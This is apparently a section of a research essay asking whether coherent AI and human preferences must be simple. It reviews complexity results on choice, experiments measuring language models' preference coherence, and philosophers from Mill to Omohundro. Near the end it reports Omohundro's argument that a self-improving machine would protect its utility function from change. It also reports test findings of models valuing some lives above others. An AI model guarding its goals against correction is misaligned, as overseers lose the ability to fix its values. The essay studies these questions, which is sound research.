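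None of these explanations involves avoiding cycles or exploitation, and Wei Dai wasn't sure how they applied to AI. A large network may be able to reason with much longer definitions than we can, and it has no academic career to advance. It might still learn a preference for simple theories from the people who wrote its training text.

It is also unclear how much people's values change when they adopt a simple theory. Another reader of Ngo's essay doubted that many self-described hardcore utilitarians really are. He thought they were more like people whose somewhat confused verbal side conflicts with the rest of them. If he is right, they have simplified how they describe their values more than the values themselves.

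### The cost of being coherent

Limited time and memory might also push an agent towards few principles by making complicated values too hard to keep coherent. The agent with the deck of 1,024 cards has 523,776 pairs of outcomes to compare. If it has a strict preference about every pair, any cycle in its preferences means that some three outcomes also form a cycle. It could therefore look for cycles by checking every group of three, but there are 178,433,024 such groups.

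A quicker test is to count how many other outcomes each outcome is preferred to. The preferences are free of cycles if and only if all 1,024 counts are different. This test checks each pair only once, but twenty yes/no features still produce about 550 billion pairs.

An agent can avoid checking triples by scoring outcomes instead of storing preferences between pairs. If it uses a procedure that gives each outcome one fixed score, and it ranks lotteries by their average score, its preferences satisfy all four axioms.

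A procedure that scores outcomes can make an agent coherent with little effort, whether the procedure is one short principle or a trained network with billions of weights that nobody can summarize. Coherence is no longer guaranteed if the score also depends on something outside the outcome, such as the order of a menu, but replacing the network with a few principles is only one way to prevent that.

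### When decisions interact

Finding the best of many outcomes can take a long time even when scoring each one is quick. Suppose the teacher is organizing a school fair and wants to please as many parents as possible. Two parents will be happy if there is music, a raffle, or both. A third will be happy as long as the fair doesn't have both. Considered alone, music looks like a good idea, because having it would please two parents and leaving it out would please only one. The same is true of the raffle. But the teacher can please all three parents only by choosing one and leaving out the other.

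With two decisions, she can try all four plans. With sixty, there are more than a billion billion plans, and a computer that tried a billion every second would take 36 years. Computer scientists call this puzzle MAX 2-SAT. Some methods are faster than trying every plan, but nobody has found one whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the puzzle's size. The conjecture P ≠ NP says, roughly, that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. If it is true, no such method exists for MAX 2-SAT.

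*Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) uses such puzzles to work out which utility functions an agent can maximize in a reasonable time when it has many decisions to make. A time counts as reasonable if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the options' description. This is a generous standard, since even the hundredth power is allowed. It concerns only how the time grows, because an agent could always memorize the best choice from any particular menu.

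The school fair becomes a problem about expected utility if one parent is drawn at random. Each decision scores 1 if it grants one of that parent's wishes and 0 otherwise, and the teacher's utility is the highest of these scores. Her expected utility is then the proportion of parents who are happy, so a quick way to maximize it would also solve the puzzle quickly. Camara proves that a similar translation exists for every utility function that treats all the decisions alike and isn't a sum of separate scores, one for each decision.

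So if P ≠ NP, a coherent agent that treats its decisions alike can choose in a reasonable time only if its utility is such a sum. This severe restriction excludes an investor who cares only about her total income and values each extra dollar less than the last. To be coherent and choose quickly enough, she would have to become indifferent to risk.

This might look like the connection between coherence and simplicity that money pumps failed to provide, but a separable utility function needn't be short. "Only the largest payment counts" is very short and intractable, whereas an agent can maximize a sum of ten thousand unrelated scores by making each decision separately. (The scores have to follow a single formula if the agent treats all its decisions alike, but that comes from the assumption that it does.)

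An agent that treats its decisions differently can also let some of them interact. In one of Camara's examples, someone chooses where to live and whether to buy items such as gasoline, snow boots and a swimsuit. The value of each purchase depends on the city but not on the other purchases, so she can work out the best purchases for each city and then compare the cities. With ten cities and a thousand yes/no purchases, she needs to calculate 20,000 scores, whereas the number of complete plans has over 300 digits. Many context-dependent values have this form. For example, once the teacher knows whether she is in a consultation or a card game, she can settle many other questions one at a time.

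To set a limit on how much decisions may interact, Camara uses a diagram with a dot for each decision and a line between any two that interact. You may delete dots and merge two joined dots into one that keeps the lines of both. The Hadwiger number is the size of the largest group you can produce this way in which every dot is joined to every other. In the cities example, it stays the same however many purchases there are. Camara calls a utility function Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions.

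When the options for each decision don't depend on the other decisions, a coherent agent can maximize any such function in a reasonable time if it can score single outcomes quickly and has a limited amount of precomputed information for each size of problem. Camara also argued that these are the only functions it can maximize in that time, but the proof assumes a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP.

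### Which assumptions still stand

The stronger conjecture, a version of the exponential time hypothesis, has turned out to be false. The hypothesis was that the worst-case time for solving a certain kind of logical puzzle grows exponentially (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). Anthropic and OpenAI both posted refutations in October 2026, and Cook reported a simpler one a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). In the version Camara used, the puzzles stay this hard even for a solver with a crib sheet. That version is also false, because the solver can ignore the crib sheet and use the new methods.

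P ≠ NP is still unproved, but most experts believe it. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence from 97% to 95% after the refutations. He raised it to 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), when AI systems proved an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture. One reason for this confidence, according to Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), is that a quick method for these logical puzzles would give a quick method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Another conjecture, about finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, had no such link to support it and was refuted that autumn.

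The result about agents that treat their decisions alike is therefore as secure as P ≠ NP. For other agents, a weaker limit still holds. If the Hadwiger number grows like some power of the number of decisions, such as its square root, the agent can't choose coherently in a reasonable time unless short crib sheets would make all those hard problems easy. The refutations don't imply that they would. It is again an open question whether an agent can maximize functions whose Hadwiger number grows faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions but slower than any such power. For a million decisions, the logarithm is about 20 and the square root is 1,000.

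### Separate scores or approximate coherence

If an agent's objective involves too much interaction among its parts to maximize exactly, the agent could switch to a utility function that is easier to maximize, which would keep its choices coherent. Or it could keep its objective and accept choices that are only fairly good and not always coherent.

Switching can cause a large loss. In an example adapted from Camara's proof, a machine will release one of 102 numbered balls, and someone has to make a hundred choices between two tickets. In each choice, one ticket pays $1 if a particular ball between 1 and 100 comes up, with a different ball each time. The other pays $1 if the ball is 101 or 102. Her objective is the square root of her total winnings.

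If she scores each choice separately, she always takes the second ticket, because it is twice as likely to pay. This gives her a 2/102 chance of winning $100, which is worth 20/102, or about 0.2. Always taking the first ticket would have given her a 100/102 chance of winning $1, which is worth about 0.98, or five times as much. With ten thousand choices and 10,002 balls, always taking the first ticket would be worth fifty times as much as always taking the second.

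She can do better by taking the decisions in order and picking whatever is best at each one given her earlier choices, as if the later ones would bring her nothing. With this method, she takes one ticket of the second kind and ninety-nine of the first, which is worth 101/102, the best possible result. At the school fair, the same method leads to a yes on music, which pleases two parents, and then a no on the raffle, which pleases the third.

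This method always achieves at least half of the best possible result if more is never worse and each gain matters less the more the agent already has. However, its choices violate the continuity axiom. For some objectives, including the square root of a total, Camara argues that no policy that is both coherent and quick enough can guarantee any fixed share of the best result, however small. The published proof relies on the logarithmic limit, which is no longer supported, but the weaker limit seems to be enough to reach the same conclusion.

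Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, take this as a reason to doubt that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility. They say that most utility functions are intractable to maximize coherently, so an agent with limited resources may do better to approximate. Their claim still seems right after the refutations, because in a typical utility function every decision interacts with every other. They acknowledge in a footnote that the worry would no longer apply if P equals NP, or if AI systems had resources vast enough to solve the relevant problems anyway.

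An agent that cares about its original objective therefore has a reason to give up some coherence before it gives up the objective. If something other than the agent were choosing the objective, the objective might be changed instead. A developer who wanted quick and predictable decisions might build a system whose values hardly interact, and training that rewarded speed might have the same effect. Decisions would be easier for such a system, but it could still have ten thousand separate values.

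## What tests of language models show about coherence and simplicity

Researchers can give a language model the same choice thousands of times, each time in a new conversation, and count the cycles in its answers. Most such experiments measure coherence. A few come close to measuring simplicity, and the two kinds of results are easy to confuse.

### A score for every outcome

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected the preferences of 23 language models over 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and told it to answer with only the letter of the one it would prefer. They generally asked about each pair ten times in each order, then calculated how often the model chose each outcome. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they tested only some of them, starting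 with a random selection and then concentrating on close comparisons between outcomes they had rarely used.

They turned the percentages into utilities with a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which reflects how much the utility fluctuates from one answer to the next. The chance of choosing x over y is then

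P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If x averages 1.5, y averages 0.5, and each variance is 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

More capable models were more coherent. For the largest models, less than 1% of triples formed a cycle. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles. The larger models' fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fit better than smaller models' did.

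Besides completeness and transitivity, the researchers tested how models value lotteries. They fitted a utility to a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared it with the average utility of the outcomes. The gap was smaller in more capable models. This was also true when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves, for example when valuing a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election, which depends on how likely each possible candidate is to be the winner.

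These results don't show whether the models' values follow from a few principles. The fit gives each outcome its own adjustable average and variance, or about a thousand adjustable numbers for 500 outcomes. The same procedure would find no cycles in the choices of the agent that ranks outcomes by a shuffled deck of cards, and would fit them almost perfectly, because each card could have its own score. It would fit a strict utilitarian's choices equally well.

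### Predicting choices from fewer numbers

Some of the other tests in the same paper do use fewer numbers. To compare amounts of different goods, such as lives saved in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to each good:

U(N) = a ln N + b

For each good, two numbers, a and b, then replace a separate score for every quantity N, and doubling the quantity always adds the same amount of utility. The curve often fitted very well, although the researchers dropped goods for which it didn't. This simplifies the values within each good, but every good still has its own a and b, and the results don't suggest any sensible principle behind them. For example, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

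The researchers also wrote twenty scenarios, each with two possible beginnings and two possible endings. If a good ending is worth 1, a bad one is worth 0, and the chance of the good ending is 70% from one beginning and 20% from the other, a model that values the beginnings only as means to the endings should value them at 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models came closer to this pattern, but it did not hold when the researchers used unrealistic odds, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. In this pattern the value of one thing follows from the value of another, as systematization requires, but each scenario only reduces four values to two.

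A third test used linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state. In larger models, probes predicted preferences almost as well as the free scores did, so these models seem to represent something like utility internally. But a large model's internal state contains thousands of numbers, and a probe can give each one its own weight, so the probes could succeed even if the models' values were very complicated.

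*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring simplicity. The researchers had models choose between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities, and described the options by 29 features, such as length, popularity and share of vowels. Five models chose the larger number 70% to 79% of the time. The researchers then fitted a weight to each feature so they could predict a choice between two new names from the names' features alone.

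We would still need to know how few features are enough. Chance can also produce apparent patterns. For example, one of the random rankings that Blumer and colleagues generated for comparison favoured the larger number only 41% of the time.

A simple rule can produce incoherent choices. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever name came first in 82% of comparisons. Picking the first name is a very simple rule, but it makes the choice between the same two names depend on their order. Rewording the question also changed how much particular features influenced the choice, often for no obvious reason.

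### Wording, order and forced choice

Critics have raised similar doubts about other ways of measuring models' values. Khan (2025) argues in *Randomness, Not Representation* that survey results about models' cultural values can be artifacts of survey design. Mazeika and colleagues checked for such artifacts by translating their questions into other languages, rephrasing them, adding typing errors, changing the labels, and placing long software logs before the questions. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed much the same.

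They also reply to the concern that a model's answers depend on the order of the options. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car. They conclude that a model forced to choose may always say "A" when it is indifferent. Averaging the two orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices, which supports this interpretation.

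But the example doesn't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap like the teacher's between her two jobs. A small bonus, such as an extra $100, could reveal the difference, but changes of several thousand dollars are too large. A format that allows only "A" or "B" also leaves no way to express a gap. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares forced choices with a format that also allows "Equal Preference" and "Depends". The teacher would probably choose "Depends" if asked whether honesty matters more than loyalty.

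### Climbing a ladder

A utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes may fail when the outcomes change slightly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the earlier list and used an AI model to write six variants of each, three with less of whatever made the outcome desirable or undesirable and three with more. After several checks, they had 100 sets of seven outcomes, each ordered from least to most desirable. They compared every outcome in these sets with 30 outside outcomes, twenty times each.

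If a model prefers rung 5 to rung 4, and rung 4 to some outside outcome, it shouldn't prefer the outside outcome to rung 5. So a higher rung should never do worse than a lower one against the same outside outcome. Models put the rungs in the right order about 97% of the time when comparing them directly. But when they compared the rungs with an outside outcome, on average only 59.5% of climbs up the ladder were free of reversals, and the best model's figure was 80.1%. Larger models weren't always more coherent, as GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4.

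This result looks much worse than a cycle rate below 1%, at least partly because the test is harder. Random triples from a list that includes kayaks and asteroids are often easy to rank, whereas neighbouring rungs are close together. A climb also has six steps, and a single reversal makes it fail. If each step had an independent 8% chance of going wrong, about 61% of climbs would pass. Ajayi and colleagues found that curves without reversals fitted the results closely, so the models mostly moved in a consistent direction.

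The same experiment shows that a short description can predict choices that are far from coherent. The researchers predicted unseen choices from a rung's position and the identity of the outside outcome, using a single slope for each ladder. One model, a version of GLM-4.5 that had not been trained as a chatbot, completed only 10.1% of its climbs without a reversal, but position still helped predict its choices on 99% of the ladders.

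### Several rankings in one model

A model's choices can form a cycle when it mixes several coherent rankings, much as the car buyer's did when she combined three criteria that each ranked the cars consistently. A model that followed each of her criteria in a third of its answers would make each choice in her cycle two-thirds of the time.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether a mixture of rankings predicts a model's choices better than a single ranking. They gave seven models sets of 50 jokes, cities, radioactive isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete, so no single ranking fits all three choices. For the isotopes and the people,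 a mixture of up to five rankings predicted unseen comparisons better than a single ranking did. For the jokes and cities, the mixture helped little or not at all.

The researchers also reject the idea that the language models have a single ranking obscured by random noise. Their test requires that if x usually beats y and y usually beats z, then x beats z at least as often as x beats y and at least as often as y beats z. This is stricter than requiring that there be no cycles. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 4, 0.5 and 0.5. Then x beats y 60% of the time, y beats z 92% of the time, and x beats z 69% of the time. These preferences fail the test without forming a cycle, and the Thurstonian model allows them because each outcome has its own variance. The athlete, the executive and the old woman do form a cycle, which the Thurstonian model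 can't reproduce.

Even a real cycle can come from inconsistent answers about facts rather than conflicting values. Chawla and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Finding several rankings also doesn't show whether any of them is simple, because each ranking in the mixture gives each of the 50 items its own free score.

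### The same outcome in a different task

Models usually make value judgements in the course of some other task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the utility experiment with 50 outcomes and five models, asking the questions either in isolation or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

Rankings in different contexts were broadly similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts. Exchange rates varied much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five rates was 2.47 times the smallest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death there when it wrote school essays, but it did so for no region when it wrote news articles or Reddit posts.

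Models may differ a lot in how much their choices depend on the scenario. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that some models' choices between short-term and long-term options shifted by more than 20 percentage points across scenarios, while other models' choices barely changed.

Whether such shifts are incoherent depends on what the model cares about. If it cares only about the outcomes, it resembles the agent that wanted dogs more while looking at one, and a trader who could switch it between tasks could exploit it. But it may be guessing what a teacher or a Reddit reader expects to hear, and then its own preferences, if it has any, may not have changed. Trhlik and colleagues leave that question to future work.

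### Preferences that do not motivate

A coherent ranking may also affect little besides answers to questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

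Judges who didn't know which outcome had been promised preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to do well, the judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time. So the models could do better work and the judges could recognize it, but the promised outcomes made no detectable difference.

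Mazeika and colleagues had found more of a connection. In response to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But these answers still show only what a model says it would choose. The argument that a reflective agent will repair its preferences to avoid losses assumes that the agent acts on them, and Zhou and Ackerman's results give some reason to doubt that the models they tested do.

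### Incoherence as scatter

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" in a different sense. They divide a model's error into bias, its consistent deviation from a target answer, and variance, the scatter of its answers over repeated attempts:

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. If the right answer is 10, a model that always outputs 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 9 half the time and 11 the other half is more accurate, with a squared error of 1, but all of that error comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1, the maximum.

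Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. Larger Qwen3 models had less of it than smaller ones on easy questions, but the same amount or more on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This matters for safety, but it doesn't measure violations of the utility axioms, which don't involve a target answer. The academic who pays the dean the same three dollars every time has cyclic preferences but no variance. A model that is indifferent between two options and picks at random has high variance but can satisfy every axiom. Low variance doesn't imply simple values either, since the agent with the shuffled deck always gives the same answers.

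### Measures of goal-directedness

Some measures of goal-directedness, by contrast, favor simplicity by design. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, study policies, rules that specify an action for every state of a small artificial world. With ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies. As in Shah's construction, each is optimal for some reward function, but some are optimal for many more reward functions than others.

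One version of their measure compares how often optimizing a random reward function produces a policy with how often choosing actions at random does. If optimization produces a policy once in 10,000 attempts, it is about 105 times as likely as random choice to produce that policy.

Another version uses only sparse reward functions, which give almost no reward outside a few states or transitions. A perfectly coherent agent with irregular rewards in all ten states might score poorly on it. A high score is therefore some evidence both that an agent's goals are simple and that it pursues them competently.

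Xu and Rivera also tried to extend the idea to a language model. They trained some copies on one randomly chosen piece of each text and others on every piece. A classifier could distinguish the two groups by their internal activity, but this doesn't show what either group values.

### A test before and after reflection

Researchers don't seem to have published an experiment that measures the coherence and simplicity of a model's values separately, before and after the model reflects on them. The closest is the ladder experiment, which Ajayi and colleagues ran with the models' reasoning switched off and on. Reasoning raised the share of climbs without reversals from 25.3% to 58.2% for GPT-5.4 Nano and from 41.3% to 58.6% for GPT-5.4, but lowered it from 79.5% to 70.7% for a version of GLM-4.5. The models reasoned before each answer, but they didn't look back over many answers and revise them.

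*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) tests whether models change their decisions in everyday dilemmas when the question names the values behind each option. Larger models were typically more likely to stick to their decisions. The test doesn't measure how many principles underlie those values.

A test that separates the two properties could go as follows:

1. Describe several hundred outcomes by a fixed list of features, and set some outcomes aside.
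2. Have the model compare pairs of outcomes in both orders, and count the cycles.
3. Find the k features that best predict its choices, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and check each prediction on the outcomes set aside.
4. Show the model its choices, including any cycles, and let it revise them.
5. Repeat the second and third steps in the light of its revisions.

The test needs unseen outcomes because separate scores for the old outcomes don't help predict choices between new ones. Accuracy should rise steeply with k and then level off if a few principles lie behind the choices, but keep rising slowly if there are many exceptions. The features should include combinations, such as "a lie in a game". The prediction method should be able to compare two options feature by feature, because adding up a score for each option can't reproduce a simple rule that leads to circular preferences, like the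 car buyer's. The instructions for reflection shouldn't ask for principles, because the model might produce some just to comply.

Removing random errors could make a model's values look simpler when they have only become more consistent. Suppose that before reflection, three features predict 70% of the model's choices and separate scores for every outcome predict 80%. After reflection, the figures are 80% and 95%. The three features now predict more choices, but they still achieve only two-thirds of the separate scores' improvement over guessing, which would be right 50% of the time (20 points out of 30 before reflection, and 30 out of 45 after).

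With that correction, there are four possible results:

- **Fewer cycles, and fewer features needed.** This would fit Ngo's prediction that values simplify, but wouldn't show that coherence was the cause. The model might have learned a taste for tidy theories from its training text. Researchers could remove the original cycles with as few reversals as possible and see whether that alone made the choices simpler.
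- **Fewer cycles, but as many features needed.** The model would have done what the teacher does when she settles her conflicts one at a time. This would count against the view that reflective agents become coherent by systematizing.
- **As many cycles, but fewer features needed.** The model would have adopted a short rule that leads in a circle, like the academic's rule about prestige and pay.
- **No change in either.** The model may have had few cycles to repair, or may have wanted to keep its values as they were. It may also have written thoughtfully about its values without this affecting its later choices.

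## Where writers infer simplicity from consistency

Some writers warn against inferring simple values from consistent ones, while others make the inference so quickly that it is easy to miss. For example, the Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *A System of Logic* that there can be only one ultimate standard of conduct, and Henry Sidgwick argued in 1874 that utilitarianism systematizes common-sense morality.

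More recent writers have discussed the question with AI in mind. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted that advanced systems would express their goals as utility functions. Soares (2016), in *You're allowed to be inconsistent*, gave advice on inner conflict. Yudkowsky argued against very simple goals in *Fake Utility Functions*, and Wei Dai asked whether our values would still be complicated after enough reflection. Ngo defended *Value systematization* against its critics, and Carlsmith treated avoiding money pumps and wanting a systematic view as separate reasons for doing ethics.

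| Writer | How the writer relates the two claims | Where simplicity comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Mill | Infers simplicity from the need to settle conflicts | Whatever settles conflicts must be a general principle |
| Ngo | Moves between them | Conflicts have no clear answer until a broader value supplies one |
| Soares | Moves between them | Accidents of time and place shouldn't affect how much we care |
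| Sidgwick | Keeps them apart | One principle explains the exceptions people already accept |
| Omohundro | Keeps them apart | He doesn't claim that goals will be simple |
| Carlsmith | Keeps them apart | A taste for system is one preference among others |
| Yudkowsky | Keeps them apart | He denies that human values are simple |
| Wei Dai | Keeps them apart | He leaves open whether reflection would make them simple |

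Eight writers can illustrate these positions but can't show how common each one is, which would take a proper survey.

### Mill's umpire

Mill reasoned that if there were several ultimate principles, one might approve an act that another condemned. We would then need "some more general principle, as umpire between them", so there can be only one ultimate principle.

Suppose the schoolteacher has two ultimate principles, honesty and kindness, and a colleague asks what she thought of his novel, which was terrible. Mill is right that she needs some way of choosing, at least if she wants a settled answer to questions like this, but she doesn't need a third principle. She could put honesty first and be as kind as honesty allows, or give each principle a weight and compare the totals. She could also keep a list that puts honesty first for pupils' essays and kindness first for colleagues' novels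 and relatives' cooking.

Writing later about utilitarianism, Mill himself said that if morality has several first principles, there should be "a determinate order of precedence among them".

An agent with such an order can be coherent and still have many principles. Suppose it has ten, and each outcome either satisfies or violates each of them. It can give an outcome 512 points for satisfying the first principle, 256 for the second, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. The other nine principles are worth only 511 points together, so they can never outweigh the first, and the same holds further down the list. If the agent ranks lotteries by their expected points, it satisfies all four axioms.

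A stricter agent might refuse even the slightest increase in the risk of lying, however much kinder it could be by accepting that risk. Its preferences would violate continuity, but the money-pump argument for continuity is weaker than those for the other axioms.

A fixed order of principles is much simpler than coherence requires. Ten principles have 3,628,800 possible orders, so specifying one takes about 22 bits, far fewer than specifying the order of a shuffled deck of cards. The teacher's list of essays, novels and cooking could take any number of bits between those two.

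Mill's conclusion is correct on one reading. He wanted a standard for comparing any two ends, and every coherent agent has one, because its utility function ranks them all. But that ranking may be arbitrary, with no short rule that generates it. Mill had something more definite in mind, since he went on to name the happiness of mankind as the standard. To get from a standard of comparison to a principle like that, he needs the premise that only something short and general can settle conflicts between ends.

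His defenders could say that a list of verdicts settles conflicts without justifying how it settles them. The complaint is fair, but it is Kagan's demand for a deeper reason behind every distinction, and someone can reject that demand and remain consistent.

### Sidgwick's better evidence

Sidgwick had a stronger case than Mill because he looked at how people handle conflicts. He examined the rules of ordinary morality and found them vague in difficult cases. For example, nearly everyone thinks we should keep our promises, but people are much less sure when someone obtained the promise by fraud, when circumstances have greatly changed, or when keeping it would hurt the person it was made to.

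He then argued that people accept roughly the exceptions that someone concerned with general happiness would make, and that they tend to appeal to happiness when two rules clash. If he was right, one principle explained a long list of rules and exceptions.

Sidgwick's argument for simplicity depends on a pattern in what people believe. It would fail if the exceptions followed no pattern, even if people applied them with perfect consistency. Someone who accepts the pattern could treat happiness as the purpose of the rules and abandon them wherever they fail to promote it, or she could treat happiness as a useful summary of rules she still cares about.

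Sidgwick didn't think reason had left him with a single principle either. He found it reasonable to pursue one's own happiness and also reasonable to pursue everyone's, and it troubled him deeply that he couldn't show the two would always coincide. Someone who counted her own happiness ten times as much as a stranger's would have a settled way of choosing between these aims, and her preferences could satisfy all four axioms. But that wouldn't have answered Sidgwick's question, which was which aim was the reasonable one.

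### Choosing when rules clash

Ngo's version of Mill's argument concerns deontologists, people who judge acts by rules such as "don't lie" and "don't kill". Ngo argued that when two of these rules clash, deontologists have no procedure for deciding what to do, so the right answer isn't well defined until they systematize. The same goes for questions like what counts as a lie.

His essay's subtitle describes systematization as "how values become coherent", so readers could easily assume that it is the only way.

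Thane Ruthenis replied that deontologists still act when their rules clash, though they may hesitate for a long time first. He proposed giving each rule its own utility function and adding up the results. To get the utilities, we can treat a rule as a prediction of how likely someone is to act in a certain way, and take the logarithms of those probabilities.

Suppose the teacher tells the truth 99% of the time when only honesty is at stake, and spares people's feelings 98% of the time when only kindness is. If we measure each value's strength by the logarithm of the odds, honesty has a strength of about 4.6 and kindness about 3.9, so she tells her colleague the truth about his novel. If she instead spared people's feelings 99.5% of the time, kindness would have a strength of about 5.3, and she would praise the book.

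Ngo objected that this only moves the vagueness somewhere else, because the result depends heavily on numbers that the rules don't supply. The example supports his objection, since we would hardly notice the difference between 98% and 99.5% in everyday life, but it reverses the verdict when the two rules clash.

But the teacher hasn't decided how much kindness matters relative to honesty. She can choose a single weighting and keep both values, or she can settle different kinds of case separately. Ngo's argument shows that she still has something to decide. To conclude that she must systematize, he must also assume either that only a broader value could decide it or that she likes simplicity.

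Ruthenis's reply doesn't show that her choices are coherent either. People who can always choose can still choose in a circle, as the teacher did with her three reference letters.

### More than one way to be consistent

Sometimes the clash is an outright contradiction. Ngo mentions people who think it right to divert a trolley by pulling a lever and wrong to push someone onto the tracks, but who also see no moral difference between acting through a lever and acting with their own hands. Carlsmith has a similar set of three claims:

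- It is wrong to let a nearby child drown to avoid ruining an expensive suit.
- It is all right to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally significant difference between the two cases.

Each sounds plausible, but they can't all be true, so even someone who doesn't believe in moral facts has to give one up.

However, there are three ways to resolve the inconsistency. You can condemn people who buy expensive suits, which gives you a simple and very demanding morality. You can excuse the man who lets the child drown, which is just as simple but much worse. Or you can decide that distance, or something associated with it, makes a moral difference, which makes your morality less simple. Consistency rules out keeping all three claims, but people who choose a simple resolution need some other reason for choosing it.

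Carlsmith notices that the money-pump argument can sound like an argument for system, but he assesses it separately from the wish for tidy values.

### Soares's feelings about strangers

In a passage Carlsmith quotes, Soares says he has stronger feelings for the people close to him, but he also values fairness and disapproves of caring more about some people because of a coincidence of time and place. He writes that "when I look upon myself and find inconsistencies, I care about resolving them." He resolved this one in favour of caring about everyone.

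Consistency did not require Soares to turn his many attachments into one broad concern, though the case can look that way at first. He disapproved of giving friends extra weight, but someone can do so and still have perfectly coherent preferences. If he counted a friend's welfare five times as much as a stranger's, he could rank every outcome by the weighted total, and no trader could exploit him.

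Soares could have ended the conflict by giving up his concern for fairness instead. He admits that some people would do so, and that his argument wouldn't prove them wrong. A person could also keep both values by being strictly fair at work and favouring friends at home. Soares chose fairness because of a moral judgement that his stronger feelings for people nearby were an arbitrary product of evolution, while his sense of fairness reflected something he valued more deeply.

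Elsewhere Soares warns against what he calls false consistency, in which people silence some of their desires or beliefs to seem consistent. He recommends treating an inner conflict as a sign that something needs investigating, and then letting the two sides negotiate. This is not a good way to end up with few principles, since a settlement that gives each side something it wants may well be longer than either side's original demands.

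### Omohundro's machines

Omohundro argues that clever machines will become coherent to avoid wasting resources. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he describes a bird that attacked its own reflection in the bumper of his family's car for hours and came back every day for a month. If such bumpers had been common while the bird's species was evolving, males that ignored them would have had more young. But evolution corrects only the mistakes that come up. A machine that could redesign itself would look for every situation in which it might waste resources, and would have a reason to remove the fault in advance.

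He qualifies this in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), where he says the machine would do so if the repair didn't take too many resources. He also imagines a robot built to play both chess and checkers. It has to decide which game to play, so it needs a way to weigh them, which a utility function provides.

This is Mill's problem of conflicting principles, but Omohundro's solution requires only a weighting. The robot could prefer chess against strong opponents and checkers against weak ones, with an exception for Sundays. He says we can build such machines with whatever preferences we like. A reader might still conclude that a coherent machine has one simple goal, because Omohundro's example of a utility function is the total number of chess games won.

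His theory even gives the machine a reason to keep complicated values. He expects it to protect its utility function, since a future version with different goals would act against its present ones. His example is a book-loving machine that an arsonist persuades to burn books.

He allows three exceptions. A machine might have a utility function that rewards it for changing that function. It might gain by adding a desire for revenge if others could see the change and would leave it alone because of it. And if its utility function took up a lot of storage, it might delete parts it didn't expect to use, though he thinks this is unlikely to matter.

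The storage exception is the closest Omohundro comes to the simplicity claim, but under it an agent would drop the values that rarely matter, and a value that fits no principle may matter often. Suppose the teacher has room to remember only one of two things, that she likes to bluff at cards or that she hates lying to doctors. If she forgets about bluffing, she'll lose 3 units of utility in each game by telling the truth. If she forgets about doctors, she'll lose 30 units in each consultation by lying. With a hundred games and one consultation ahead of her, she would lose 300 units by forgetting about bluffing and only 30 by forgetting about doctors, so she should remember the exception for card games.

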